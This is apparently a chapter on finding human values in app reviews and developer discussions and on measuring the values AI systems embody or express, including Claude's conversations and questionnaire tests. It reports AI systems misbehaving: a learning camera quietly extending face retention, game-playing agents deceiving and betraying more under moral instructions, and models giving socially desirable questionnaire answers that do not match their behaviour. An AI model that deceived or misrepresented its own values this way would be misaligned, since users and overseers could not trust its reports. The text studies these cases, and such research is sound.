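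Complaints about cheating came mostly from game players, some of whom believed that the dice were rigged. The researchers recorded users' perceptions and accepted that the accusations might be untrue. A player who keeps losing may suspect fair dice, so until someone tests the dice, these complaints are evidence only of an attributed disvalue.

To detect such complaints, the team trained five kinds of classifier on the 401 complaints and 401 reviews that contained honesty words but no complaint. BERT, an early language model, first turned each review into 768 numbers that reflected the meanings of its words in context. The best classifier had a precision of 0.949 and a recall of 0.841.

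The classifier would probably do worse in practice. Half of the reviews in this balanced set were complaints, compared with about one in twelve of those the word search had found. The classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the reviews that were not complaints. Applied to all 4,885 reviews, it would correctly flag about 340 complaints but raise about 240 false alarms, reducing its precision to just under 0.6. This estimate is rough, because the published proportions are consistent with a test on only 81 reviews, two of them false alarms. Obie and colleagues also report that the classifier scored 262 times better than random guessing, but they calculated the score for random guessing on all 236,660 reviews and the classifier's score on the balanced set.

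### Values in developers' discussions

Developers of open-source software discuss bugs and proposed changes in public threads called issues. Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues (2021) read 1,097 issues from three Android apps: Signal for messages, K-9 for email and Focus for web browsing. They identified 20 value themes and described what each meant in software engineering. Privacy, freedom, usability and efficiency were the most common.

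In the study of twelve apps, privacy accounted for less than 2% of the violations. Developers may care about privacy more than reviewers do, but the choice of projects could also explain the difference. Signal's developers promote it as a private messenger, and Nurwidyantoro and colleagues found that an app's functions and stated values could contribute to the values found in its discussions. People who read whole threads can also recognise a privacy concern that uses none of the keywords in a dictionary.

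| | Reviews of twelve apps | Honesty in reviews | Three Android projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 22,119 reviews | 236,660 reviews | 1,097 issues |
| Method | Word counts and sentiment | Word search, reading by hand, then a classifier | Reading by hand |
| Precision and recall | 0.69 and 0.83 | 0.95 and 0.84 on a balanced set | 0.58 and 0.74 for a later classifier |
| Categories | 50 of Schwartz's specific values | Ten kinds of dishonesty | 20 value themes |

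The same group wanted developers to see such results while they worked. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* proposed a tool with three views. An overview would show how many issues concerned each value, a list would label each issue with its values, and a timeline would show when each concern came up. A project manager could use the overview to set priorities, and a tester could use the list to check that developers had dealt with every privacy issue before a release. The 15 practitioners the group interviewed wanted automatic labelling, partly because people forget to label issues by hand, and links back to the original discussions.

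*On the Presence of Human Values in Software Development Artefacts* (Nurwidyantoro, 2022) describes a later, working version of the dashboard and its automatic detection. The 1,097 issues contained too few examples of individual values, such as privacy or freedom, to train a classifier for each, so the dashboard could show only whether an issue concerned any value. On average, each round of testing included 37 issues that concerned values and 73 that did not. The classifier found 27 of the 37, but also flagged 20 of the 73. A manager who relied on it would waste a good deal of time and would still have to read each thread to learn which value it concerned, though the links that the practitioners had asked for would make this easier.

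### Language models as labellers

These results date from 2021 and 2022, and researchers have since turned to methods that use more context. *HumVDetClas* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several classifiers to detect value violations in app reviews, then sorts the violations into categories. Other researchers use large language models, which can interpret a whole review and explain their answers. Such a model might flag what the man with the door camera wrote about his wife.

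Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts*, had ChatGPT look for values in the documentation of mobile APIs, the functions that a phone's operating system offers to apps. Experts discussed the findings with ChatGPT, and some of the assessments changed on each side. The experts also had to remove explanations that were convincing but inaccurate. Such explanations are a new kind of risk because they may persuade a developer who doesn't know the software well, whereas anyone can see why "tamed" led to a mistake about obedience. *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts* therefore combines ChatGPT with human assessment to state the conditions under which an API might violate a value. A developer can then check whether those conditions hold in her own app. The paper tests the method on 1,200 Android and iOS APIs.

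The clearest figures on agreement come from *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of social media posts. It further trained the language model GPT-4o on posts whose values people had largely agreed on, then compared the model's ratings with people's, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between the model and a person was 0.294, which was 46% higher than the correlation between two people (only about 0.20). The model's ratings also differed from the average human rating by 0.76 points, compared with 1.11 for an individual rater.

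*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a smaller advantage for the model on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's average error was 0.95 and an individual's was 1.07, though individuals did better on stimulation, hedonism and achievement. Measuring error this way favours cautious raters, because average ratings are seldom extreme and moderate ratings will usually be fairly close to them. The correlation in *Whose Values?* is better evidence, since a model that gave every post a middling rating would not rank the posts correctly.

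A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, partly because people often disagree about which value a text expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations, with two annotators per text. Using definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values, they chose the most prominent value in each text. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.58). These texts were probably easier than most, because two language models had already agreed on a label for each one. At least one annotator chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, which suggests that many disagreements were between two reasonable readings.

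App reviews differ from social media posts, so a model's accuracy on one may not carry over to the other. *What About Emotions?* (2025) is somewhat encouraging because it found that language models reached substantial agreement with people when labelling emotions in app reviews. But it also found full automation difficult, and emotions are often more explicit in a review than values are.

### People who write no reviews

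Reviewers choose to write, and people who are furious or delighted probably do so more often than people who find an app acceptable. Better labelling would not correct for this. A quarter of the reviews could therefore contain a complaint about values when far more or far fewer than a quarter of the users have one. Some complaints may also have been deleted, since six of the 401 complaints about honesty were about reviews being deleted.

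Readers who don't object to a post may still disapprove of it. In *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022) studied 2,000 comments on a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They judged that 315 comments accused a post of violating a human value. For example, one commenter warned that spammers could use a piece of code to email thousands of people. Yet 76% of the posts accused of violations received no downvotes. Many readers may have thought the posts harmless, but users also lose a point of reputation when they downvote an answer. Newcomers' objections are even less likely to appear, because a user needs 50 points to comment on any post.

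People a product excludes may leave no record. If a blind tenant learns that she cannot use a smart lock's app, she may buy an ordinary lock and never review the smart one. The wife in the camera example may not have the app, or know that her husband uses it to watch her. An inspector who found no complaints from either woman would still not know whether the products served them well. The inspector could ask an organisation for blind people to test the lock, and interview the other people in the camera owner's home without him in the room.

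## Applying the accounts and design methods to AI systems

An ordinary door camera works the same way until its maker changes it, but one that recognises faces may behave differently after a month of use, because its software has learned who visits often and which alerts the owner ignores. An inspector who wants to know which values such a camera embodies therefore has to examine how it behaves after use as well as when it is new.

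### Five components of an AI system

Van de Poel extends his account of embodied value to AI by treating an AI system as a special kind of sociotechnical system. A traditional sociotechnical system, such as a railway, consists of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions (the rules that people follow). An AI system also contains artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are programs or robots that act on their own, respond to their surroundings and adapt to them. Technical norms are rules in computer code that govern how these agents behave.

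An institution can embody a value in much the same way as an artefact, if people designed it for that value and following it serves the value as a result. The Dutch rule that drivers must keep to the right or pay a fine embodies traffic safety. Van de Poel also counts rules without a penalty, such as the expectation that residents greet their neighbours, which embodies politeness. A technical norm must meet the same conditions, and its designers must be human. A norm that several programs developed among themselves would therefore embody no value, even if it were useful.

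People have values and can build them into things, but van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that people embody values, because people are not designed. Artificial agents can embody values because people design them, but these agents have no intentions, so they cannot build values into anything else.

For a system that somebody designed as a whole, the condition is the familiar one. The designers must have designed it for the value, and the value must be realised when the people and programs in it follow the relevant rules and norms. But most AI systems grow out of older systems, one component at a time, so van de Poel relaxes the condition:

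A sociotechnical system embodies a value if the components that people designed for that value make the system conducive to it.

Not every component has to embody the value, and the people in the system need not personally care about it.

Suppose a company sells a door camera that recognises faces and tells the owner who is outside. The owner's residents' association requires members to post a clip of any unfamiliar visitor in the street's group chat within an hour or leave the group.

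| Component | In this example | Effect on callers' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefact | A chip that recognises faces inside the camera | Embodies privacy, because it keeps faces off the company's servers |
| Human agents | The owner, her family, her neighbours and callers | Have their own values, which may conflict |
| Institution | The association's rule about unfamiliar callers | Works against privacy, although the association adopted it for safety |
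| Artificial agent | The program that learns to recognise regular callers | Depends on what it learns and keeps |
| Technical norm | "Delete the face of an unnamed caller after one day" | Embodies privacy |

If everyone follows the rules, a clip of a woman who rings at ten to collect for charity will be on forty phones by eleven. The camera deletes its record of her face the next day, but the clip stays on her neighbours' phones. The system as a whole does not embody privacy, although two of its components do. To fix this, the association could drop its rule, or the company could stop the app from exporting clips of unnamed people. Van de Poel considers institutions especially promising places to make such changes, because they play a large part in holding a system together.

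The company might object that the group chat is not part of its product. The condition for a whole system does not specify what belongs to the system, so the inspector may have to report one verdict for the camera as sold and another for the camera as used on this street. The objection is much weaker if the company's own app has a button for posting to the chat.

A system might also pass because of a rule that hardly anyone follows, since the condition concerns what happens when people follow the rules. For example, the company's terms might require owners to get a caller's consent before saving her name with her face, even though hardly any owner does. Van de Poel calls such rules "empty institutions" and treats them as one reason why an embodied value may not be realised. This seems too generous to a company that can write any rule it likes into its terms. An inspector should give credit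 for a rule only if people generally follow it or the software enforces it.

### Losing a value by learning

In van de Poel's terms, an artificial agent "disembodies" a value when the agent originally embodied that value but has adapted so that it no longer serves it under normal circumstances. Suppose the engineers let the software adjust the one-day limit on unnamed faces to reduce needless alerts. The owner keeps dismissing alerts about the same dog walkers. Storing faces for longer prevents these alerts, so the software extends the limit, and by spring it keeps every face for three months. Nobody decided to sacrifice the callers' privacy, and the owner may never notice the change.

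Van de Poel suggests making some technical norms unalterable and having people monitor and redesign the system. A fixed limit of one day would have prevented this change, but engineers can only set limits they think of. The software might instead have learned to recognise the dog walkers by their coats and kept a record of those. Many AI products do not learn after release, because their makers train a model once and replace it only in an update. Such products can still lose a value in an update, but the maker knows when to check.

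On this account, a program can lose a value by accident but can gain one only if a designer intends it. If the camera's owner deleted every clip showing next door's garden, the software might learn to stop recording the garden. The neighbours would then have more privacy, but the camera would not embody privacy on their behalf, because no designer intended the change. If the company noticed the behaviour and deliberately kept it, van de Poel could count that as redesign.

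This is awkward for AI because engineers now build much of it by training it on examples. Van de Poel says that programs that can reason about values typically embody some if their designers start from an ethical theory. Those that acquire values from their surroundings embody none at first, and may pick up bad values as well as good ones. The account could still apply if we look for the designers' intentions in how they trained the program. If engineers chose examples of considerate behaviour so that the camera would protect callers, they designed it for privacy even though they wrote no rule about it. If they trained it only to predict which alerts an owner will open, they did not design it for privacy, whatever it learned. An inspector would then need records of the training, whereas on Klenk's account she would only have to find out what the software now lets people do.

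Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that AI systems should change their values over time because people's values change, for example when society becomes more concerned about sustainability. They also observe that people make temporary compromises. An employee who values honesty may follow her manager's instruction to withhold something from a client during negotiations. A program that learned her values from her behaviour at the time could easily infer that honesty mattered little to her.

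A camera that could adapt to changing values could also lose good ones. It would be safer for the software to propose a change and for a person to approve it. That person should not always be the owner, because the camera learns from the owner's reactions, while the privacy at stake is that of people who never use the app.

### Programs that represent moral values

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use artificial agents to argue against the value-neutrality thesis. Pitt defines a value as a kind of endorsement, which a bridge cannot give. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that some programs, unlike bridges, make decisions. A program that plays the board game Go, for example, chooses moves that bring it closer to its goal of winning. They conclude that a program embodies a moral value if it also contains a model that ranks its options morally, and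 this ranking leads it to choose reliably in line with that value.

They do not think that good behaviour is enough for a system to embody a value. A cash machine shows customers their true balance, but they say it does not embody honesty, because it contains no representation of any moral concept. They take the example from the philosopher James Moor, who calls such machines "implicit" ethical agents and contrasts them with "explicit" ones, which can represent and reason about ethical categories. Van de Poel uses the same terms but would say that a cash machine embodies honesty if its designers built it to be honest and it is.

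To show that such programs exist, Swoboda and Lauwaert cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with 134 text-based adventure games, in which players choose what a character does next. Pan and colleagues labelled the choices for thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and deception. One program learned to play by collecting rewards for achievements in the games. The researchers then gave it an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgements. This model scored each option for immorality, and a higher score lowered the program's estimate of the reward from that option. With the conscience, the program committed less of ten kinds of wrongdoing but more deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another test, a language model played the games with and without instructions to behave morally. With the instructions, it committed marginally more deception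 but less of every other kind of wrongdoing.

One objection is that a program can represent a value without serving it. A swindler, for example, needs a good idea of what an honest person would say. If the engineers had made a high immorality score raise the expected reward instead of lowering it, the program would have sought out cruel options using the same representation of morality. Swoboda and Lauwaert can answer that they require the program to choose reliably in line with the value. But then the reliable behaviour seems to be the main reason to say that the program embodies the value, and a cash machine can behave that way without a representation. They also say that the neutrality thesis fails if a technology's design gives us good reason to expect effects in line with a value. The design of an honest cash machine gives us such a reason, so by this criterion they did not need AI to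 refute the thesis.

The results for deception show why the difference matters. The language model's instructions included "do not lie", yet it deceived slightly more than before. It presumably had some representation of honesty, but the instructions did not make it more conducive to honesty. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the artificial conscience's training examples may not have clearly marked white lies as wrong, and that betrayal was sometimes the more ethical choice, but they had no access to the data that would settle this. The experiments are better evidence that a program can embody a concern to avoid killing or theft, at least in games, than that it can embody honesty.

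Pitt could also reply that having a goal is not the same as endorsing anything. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a target and acts to reach it. If that counts as endorsement, an old thermostat is as good a counterexample to Pitt's view as a Go program. If endorsement requires something more, such as caring about the outcome, the Go program may not endorse anything either, and Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that programs have beliefs or desires.

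Representations of values may still be useful. A cash machine's honesty is limited to things like balances, while a program with a general model of honesty might apply it to a situation its designers never imagined. Van de Poel sees this potential advantage but warns that relying heavily on such programs could undermine people's moral autonomy and responsibility.

### Value sensitive design for systems that learn

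*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes a hypothetical tax office that trains a neural network to choose which tax declarations need extra checks. The designers want the network to be free from bias, so they remove ethnicity from the data. They may also have to remove postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. If the network learns from the past decisions of experienced officials, it may copy their prejudices. If it learns instead from which checks uncovered fraud, it may still be biased. For example, the office finds fraud only in the declarations it checks, so a group that is checked more often will also account for more of the detected cases.

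Umbrello and van de Poel call this sort of bias "emergent", because nobody intended or foresaw it, and "opaque", because people may not be able to detect it by inspecting the network. In response, they propose three changes to value sensitive design.

One way to apply these design methods to AI systems is to give designers a set of norms written for AI, which they can put in the middle level of a value hierarchy. These norms come from work on "AI for social good". They include testing a system in small steps before wide release, explaining it in a way that suits the audience, and removing irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data.

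Another change is to separate the values a system promotes from those it must respect. Designers try to achieve the promoted values as fully as possible within limits set by the respected values. For the door camera, safety might be a promoted value and callers' privacy a respected one. The engineers then could not keep face data for three months merely because it helped catch more burglars.

The respected values include the European expert group's four principles for AI. For promoted values, Umbrello and van de Poel use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which they consider the best approximation of what people collectively believe to be valuable. This again raises the problem that people can be wrong about what is valuable. The goals are also so broad that a camera company could probably connect its product to "peace, justice and strong institutions" without changing it.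 Umbrello and van de Poel recognize that companies can use the goals to make bad technology look respectable, so they insist that designs also stay within the limits set by the respected values.

The remaining change is to continue the design process for as long as people use the system. Designers monitor the system's effects and redesign it if it fails to serve the intended values or causes unexpected harm.

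Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, an app from Germany's public health institute that asked people in April 2020 to donate data such as their heart rate, sleep patterns and postcode. They call it a contact tracing app but describe its purpose as mapping probable infections. Several of the dangers they discuss apply more to apps that trace people's contacts. Employers might make such an app compulsory, and users might turn off their phones to hide a meeting. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and experts warned that a tracing app could also make people feel safe and keep less distance, which would spread the disease. Engineers could not discover this by testing the software alone, so Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials that start very small and gradually grow, as with new drugs.

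They applied their process to the app only after its release, as an illustration, so the example does not show that following the process would have produced a better app. It does show why a designer might need to go back to stakeholders after a trial, since people often cannot predict how a new product will change their behaviour.

### Whose values AI developers start from

People who build AI may want different things from it than everyone else does. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed three groups in the United States for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had responses from 516 of the 743 people recruited as a representative sample of the population, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and 140 of 175 AI practitioners.

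Each respondent chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of twelve. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers gave broadly similar answers. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and chose safety and performance less often.

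Practitioners also tended to rate individual values as less important in a particular situation than the public did. After adjusting for the situation and for respondents' backgrounds, Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners rated privacy 0.08 lower than the public, against a baseline of 0.82. They even rated fairness slightly lower, although they chose it more often. These results are compatible because someone can put fairness ahead of safety while rating both lower than other people do.

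Part of the difference was due to the practitioners' demographics and political leanings. Women made up 40% of practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, while black respondents made up 2.2% of practitioners and 15% of the sample. Women and black respondents generally gave higher ratings, and their smaller share among practitioners explained about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to lean liberal (52% against 26%), which explained about 27% of their different view of fairness. Hiring a more representative workforce might therefore narrow the gap, but much of it would probably remain.

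When values conflicted, most respondents put privacy before performance, and safety before autonomy. The public divided almost equally between fairness and performance. Respondents in all three groups favoured performance for a system that diagnosed patients or recommended films, and fairness for one that assessed loans or selected advertisements. A company that makes door cameras could not assume that a ranking from any of these cases applies to its product.

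The survey is a limited guide to what practitioners think. Of the 175 recruits, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. The survey defined a safe system partly as one that "performs reliably", so some people who chose safety may have wanted a product that works. Differences between groups were small compared with those between individuals. The situation, the respondent's group and all the background questions together explained only 8% of the variation in privacy ratings.

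Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify going against a widely held preference, though they do not think a popular ranking is automatically right. Under such a guideline, if the camera's engineers wanted to keep faces longer to improve recognition, they would have to write down why they were putting performance before privacy.

A survey of this kind does not reveal people's reasons. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of practitioners who work on AI agents, examines both which values they choose and how they justify their priorities.

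### Inspecting a system that keeps changing

Much of an inspector's preparation is the same for AI as for any connected device. She can list the people who live with the camera or walk past it, work out what privacy means for each of them, and read the company's terms and the residents' association's rules. She can also ask ethical questions, such as what would happen if every house had such a camera, without knowing how the software recognises faces.

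She would have to repeat her tests of the camera in use. She could ask forty volunteers to ring the bell, then check whose faces the camera keeps and whether it confuses some groups of people more than others. She would run the same test after every update. If the cameras adapt to their owners, two that were identical in the shop may behave differently a year later, so she should also test some borrowed from people's homes. She would need to repeat her interviews too, because the charity collector could not have objected to the group chat before the association started it.

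Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which checks that a system correctly incorporates the intended values, from validation, which checks that its decisions agree with human values. The inspector can verify that the camera deletes unnamed faces after a day. To validate the limit, she has to ask whether a day is short enough and whether visitors have any privacy left once the neighbours have seen the clip. Tzeng and Dignum leave open what "correct" alignment would look like, so repeating a test will not settle every dispute about its result.

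Methods that start from a feature and work back to its purpose can fail for learned behaviour. An analyst may be able to recover an engineer's reason for choosing the one-day limit. But if the camera sends more alerts about young men than about old women, there may be no such reason, because nobody chose this. The engineers can explain what data they used and what they trained the software to predict, but the inspector has to measure the alerts herself. Checking that the software has no entry for age or sex does not establish that the camera is fair, since the software can infer both from the picture. She also cannot rely on a certificate issued before the sale if the camera has since spent a year learning from one suspicious owner.

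## Measuring the values that language models express

Suppose the door camera's maker adds a chat assistant to its app, and an owner asks it how to get an alert whenever his wife goes out. The assistant might explain the setting, refuse to help or suggest that he talk to her. It runs on a language model, which developers train first to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and then to give the kinds of answers that people or other programs have rated highly. The model stores what it learns in billions of numbers, not in rules that engineers wrote, so the inspector can't find its values by reading its code.

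Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, says it cannot be certain that a model will keep to the values it was trained for, so it wants to observe the model's values in real conversations. Other researchers give models questionnaires, make them choose between values, or study their makers' documents and training data. Most of these methods measure expressed values, which are those that a model's answers state or favour. A model can express respect for privacy in one answer and ignore privacy in the next, so an expressed value is evidence, but not proof, that the system embodies that value.

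### Values in Claude's conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them. Many conversations, such as a request for the chemical formula for photosynthesis, leave little room for values, so the team had a smaller Claude model rate each conversation on a four-point scale from purely objective to purely subjective. They kept those rated in the more subjective half of the scale, which left 308,210 conversations, 44% of the sample.

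Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's answers, in one to four words each. The team counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer. For example, if a user complained that his job didn't match his role, the model might label a suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to use the job to build new skills "professional growth". To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations, and the software discarded any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

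This produced 3,307 different values. Software converted each value's label into numbers that reflect its meaning and grouped similar labels. A language model named the groups and assigned labels to them. The researchers repeated the process on the groups, which gave 266 groups, then 26, then five, and edited the names and descriptions by hand. They had asked for five top-level groups, so the result does not show that there are exactly five kinds of value.

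| Top-level category | What it covers | Share of all values expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Efficiency, quality, getting things done | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Accuracy, logic, sound knowledge | 22.2% |
| Social | Relationships, community, respect | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security, preventing harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Growth, autonomy, self-expression | 11.1% |

The most common individual values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, as one would expect of an assistant. The rarer values are more informative because they depend on the subject. Huang and colleagues looked for values and tasks that occurred together more often than they would by chance. Suppose 2% of conversations were about relationships and 1% expressed "healthy boundaries". By chance, about 62 of the 308,210 conversations would combine the two, so several hundred would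 indicate a strong connection. The researchers found that "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It resisted mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content, and in those conversations it was more likely to state its values openly. An inspector could learn more about what the camera's assistant would refuse to do from a few hundred requests like the husband's than from thousands of questions about battery life.

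### Checking Claude's labels

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the labels covered them without reading too much into the text. They approved the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases. This is reassuring, but it is easier to approve reasonable labels than to choose the same ones independently. In the study of Russian texts described earlier, two people who each had to choose one value per text agreed on only 62.4% of the texts. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much their reviewers agreed with one another.

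The labels also depended on the question Claude was asked. When the team asked it to find only values that users had explicitly stated, it found some in 45.1% of conversations. When the team asked how Claude had responded to values that users "expressed or strongly implied", its answers indicated such values in 64.3%. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting only one could mislead readers about how often people reveal their values to a chatbot.

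It can also be difficult to decide whose values a response expresses. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, religious devotion influences the text, but it seems odd to attribute that devotion to Claude. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem. It is worse for persuasive writing, where the user has asked the model to make somebody else's values sound attractive.

Another problem is that Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude to label Claude's own behaviour. Since Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, they may tend to label an answer as helpful even when a customer would find it useless. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but suggest that Claude may understand the principles behind its own answers better than another model would. The human checks would probably have caught gross errors, but not a slight tendency to label generously. It would help to have another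 company's model and several independent people label the same public conversations, then compare the results.

Outside researchers have begun to study such data. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each asked their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish inconvenient findings, but Claude labelled the conversations and the groups saw only the totals. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and check the answers against the text. However, people use chatbots more casually in WildChat, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

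### How values vary between models and languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, merged the 3,307 values into 339, because comparing models on thousands of separate values would be impractical. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 newer conversations, split equally among three models and twenty languages. The researchers looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised them on four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (producing a polished, confident result).

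After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. The gap of 0.38 is small compared with the variation between conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. The four scales capture just 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so two models with similar profiles could still differ on something important, such as privacy.

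The values Claude expressed also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of its quality. It does not yet know how much of this variation reflects reasonable differences in manners and how much is a fault in training. An inspector who tested the camera's assistant only in English could misjudge how it treats users who speak to it in other languages.

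### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers can also test a model before anyone has used it, by giving it a questionnaire. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, in which a model rates from 1 to 6 how much it resembles, for instance, a person who finds it important to take care of those close to her. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times, with five different prompts. Researchers can compute a model's value profile by averaging its ratings for each value and subtracting its average over all items, which corrects for a tendency to agree with every item.

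A person who answers this item can think of her family, but it is unclear what a model's answer refers to. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, nevertheless finds that models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to reject power and achievement. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for universalism and benevolence in ten models, but most of them gave little weight to conformity or security. The choice of models and questionnaire version may explain the difference.

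Another explanation is that small changes in a question can alter the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the surveys. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of reversing the options for a cultural difference.

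Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly, by having models compare job application letters rewritten to suggest different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Asking the model to give reasons before its rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of changing the role is weaker evidence of instability, since a coach and a manager could reasonably look for different things in a letter.

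These tests used the same kind of rating scale as Schwartz's questionnaire, though none used the questionnaire itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports similar problems with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Some models' answers changed when "God" lost its capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a z, and models chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) varies four parts of a prompt in five ways each, which produces 625 versions of a single personality question.

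Averaging over many versions makes the result more repeatable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further by using the probability a model gives to every possible answer instead of a single reply. Each answer counts for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. If an answer with a probability of 0.8 counts +1 for security and one with a probability of 0.2 counts −1, the question contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the security score. This removes the random variation that comes from relying on a single reply, but somebody still has to decide which answers count for or against each value.

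### Whether the questionnaires predict behaviour

A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to what a model does. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with how the models were likely to answer 104 real, ordinary requests, each with five possible responses. An earlier study had linked these responses to Schwartz's values by asking 681 people how closely each response matched their own thinking, then comparing their ratings with their value scores.

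Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each response, without asking the models to write anything, then ranked the ten values by the probability of the responses linked to them. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the longer questionnaire and the ranking based on responses was only 0.31. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower than in the questionnaire results.

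The researchers think that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing and give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the values less obvious, the models became less consistent. But people's questionnaire scores helped predict which responses they would identify with, so the choice of responses alone does not explain the mismatch. The method has its own weakness, since a model might never write any of the five responses it is offered. Even so, this kind of test is a better guide to how the camera's assistant will answer the husband than the assistant's rating of an item about loyalty.

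### Rankings from forced choices

Another approach is to make a model choose between values and count how often it picks each one. For example, an inspector could give the camera's assistant 300 situations, each with two possible answers that favour different values.

| Values in conflict | Situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and privacy | 100 | Safety 60, privacy 40 |
| Safety and convenience | 100 | Safety 80, convenience 20 |
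| Privacy and convenience | 100 | Privacy 90, convenience 10 |

A value's win rate is its number of wins divided by the number of situations in which it was an option. Safety's win rate is (60 + 80) ÷ 200 = 70%, privacy's is (40 + 90) ÷ 200 = 65%, and convenience's is (20 + 10) ÷ 200 = 15%. The ranking is therefore safety, privacy, convenience.

However, the ranking depends on the mix of situations. If the inspector had included 200 conflicts between privacy and convenience, and privacy had won the same proportion of them as before, its overall win rate would have been (40 + 180) ÷ 300 = 73%. Privacy would have moved into first place even though the assistant behaved in exactly the same way. Rankings by win rate are therefore comparable only if every value is tested against the others equally often, and in conflicts of similar difficulty.

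*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) applies forced choices to Schwartz's ten values, using 366,120 responses from eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92.2% of the cases where it was an option, security in 77.7% and power in 5.3%. Four models put universalism first and the other four put security first. The statistical uncertainty for the leading values was only about one percentage point, but this figure accounts only for random variation, and other situations or wording might have changed the order.

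Huang, Qin and colleagues made the choices more realistic. They took 3,000 requests for advice from the website Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each based on one of Schwartz's values. The ten models they tested chose one of four actions for each question. The models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more, whereas the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of the variation between people may be noise, because each person answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, in five wordings each.

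The models may also have agreed partly because some actions were more sensible, whatever the adviser's values. If somebody asks how to deal with a grieving colleague, the action based on benevolence is probably better advice than the one based on power, and any competent adviser would choose it. The average human profile matched the average model profile almost perfectly, which fits this explanation. The choices were only weakly correlated with the questionnaire profiles, at an average of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Rewording changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3% of their average size, compared with 2.5% for the choices.

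### Utility Engineering and its critics

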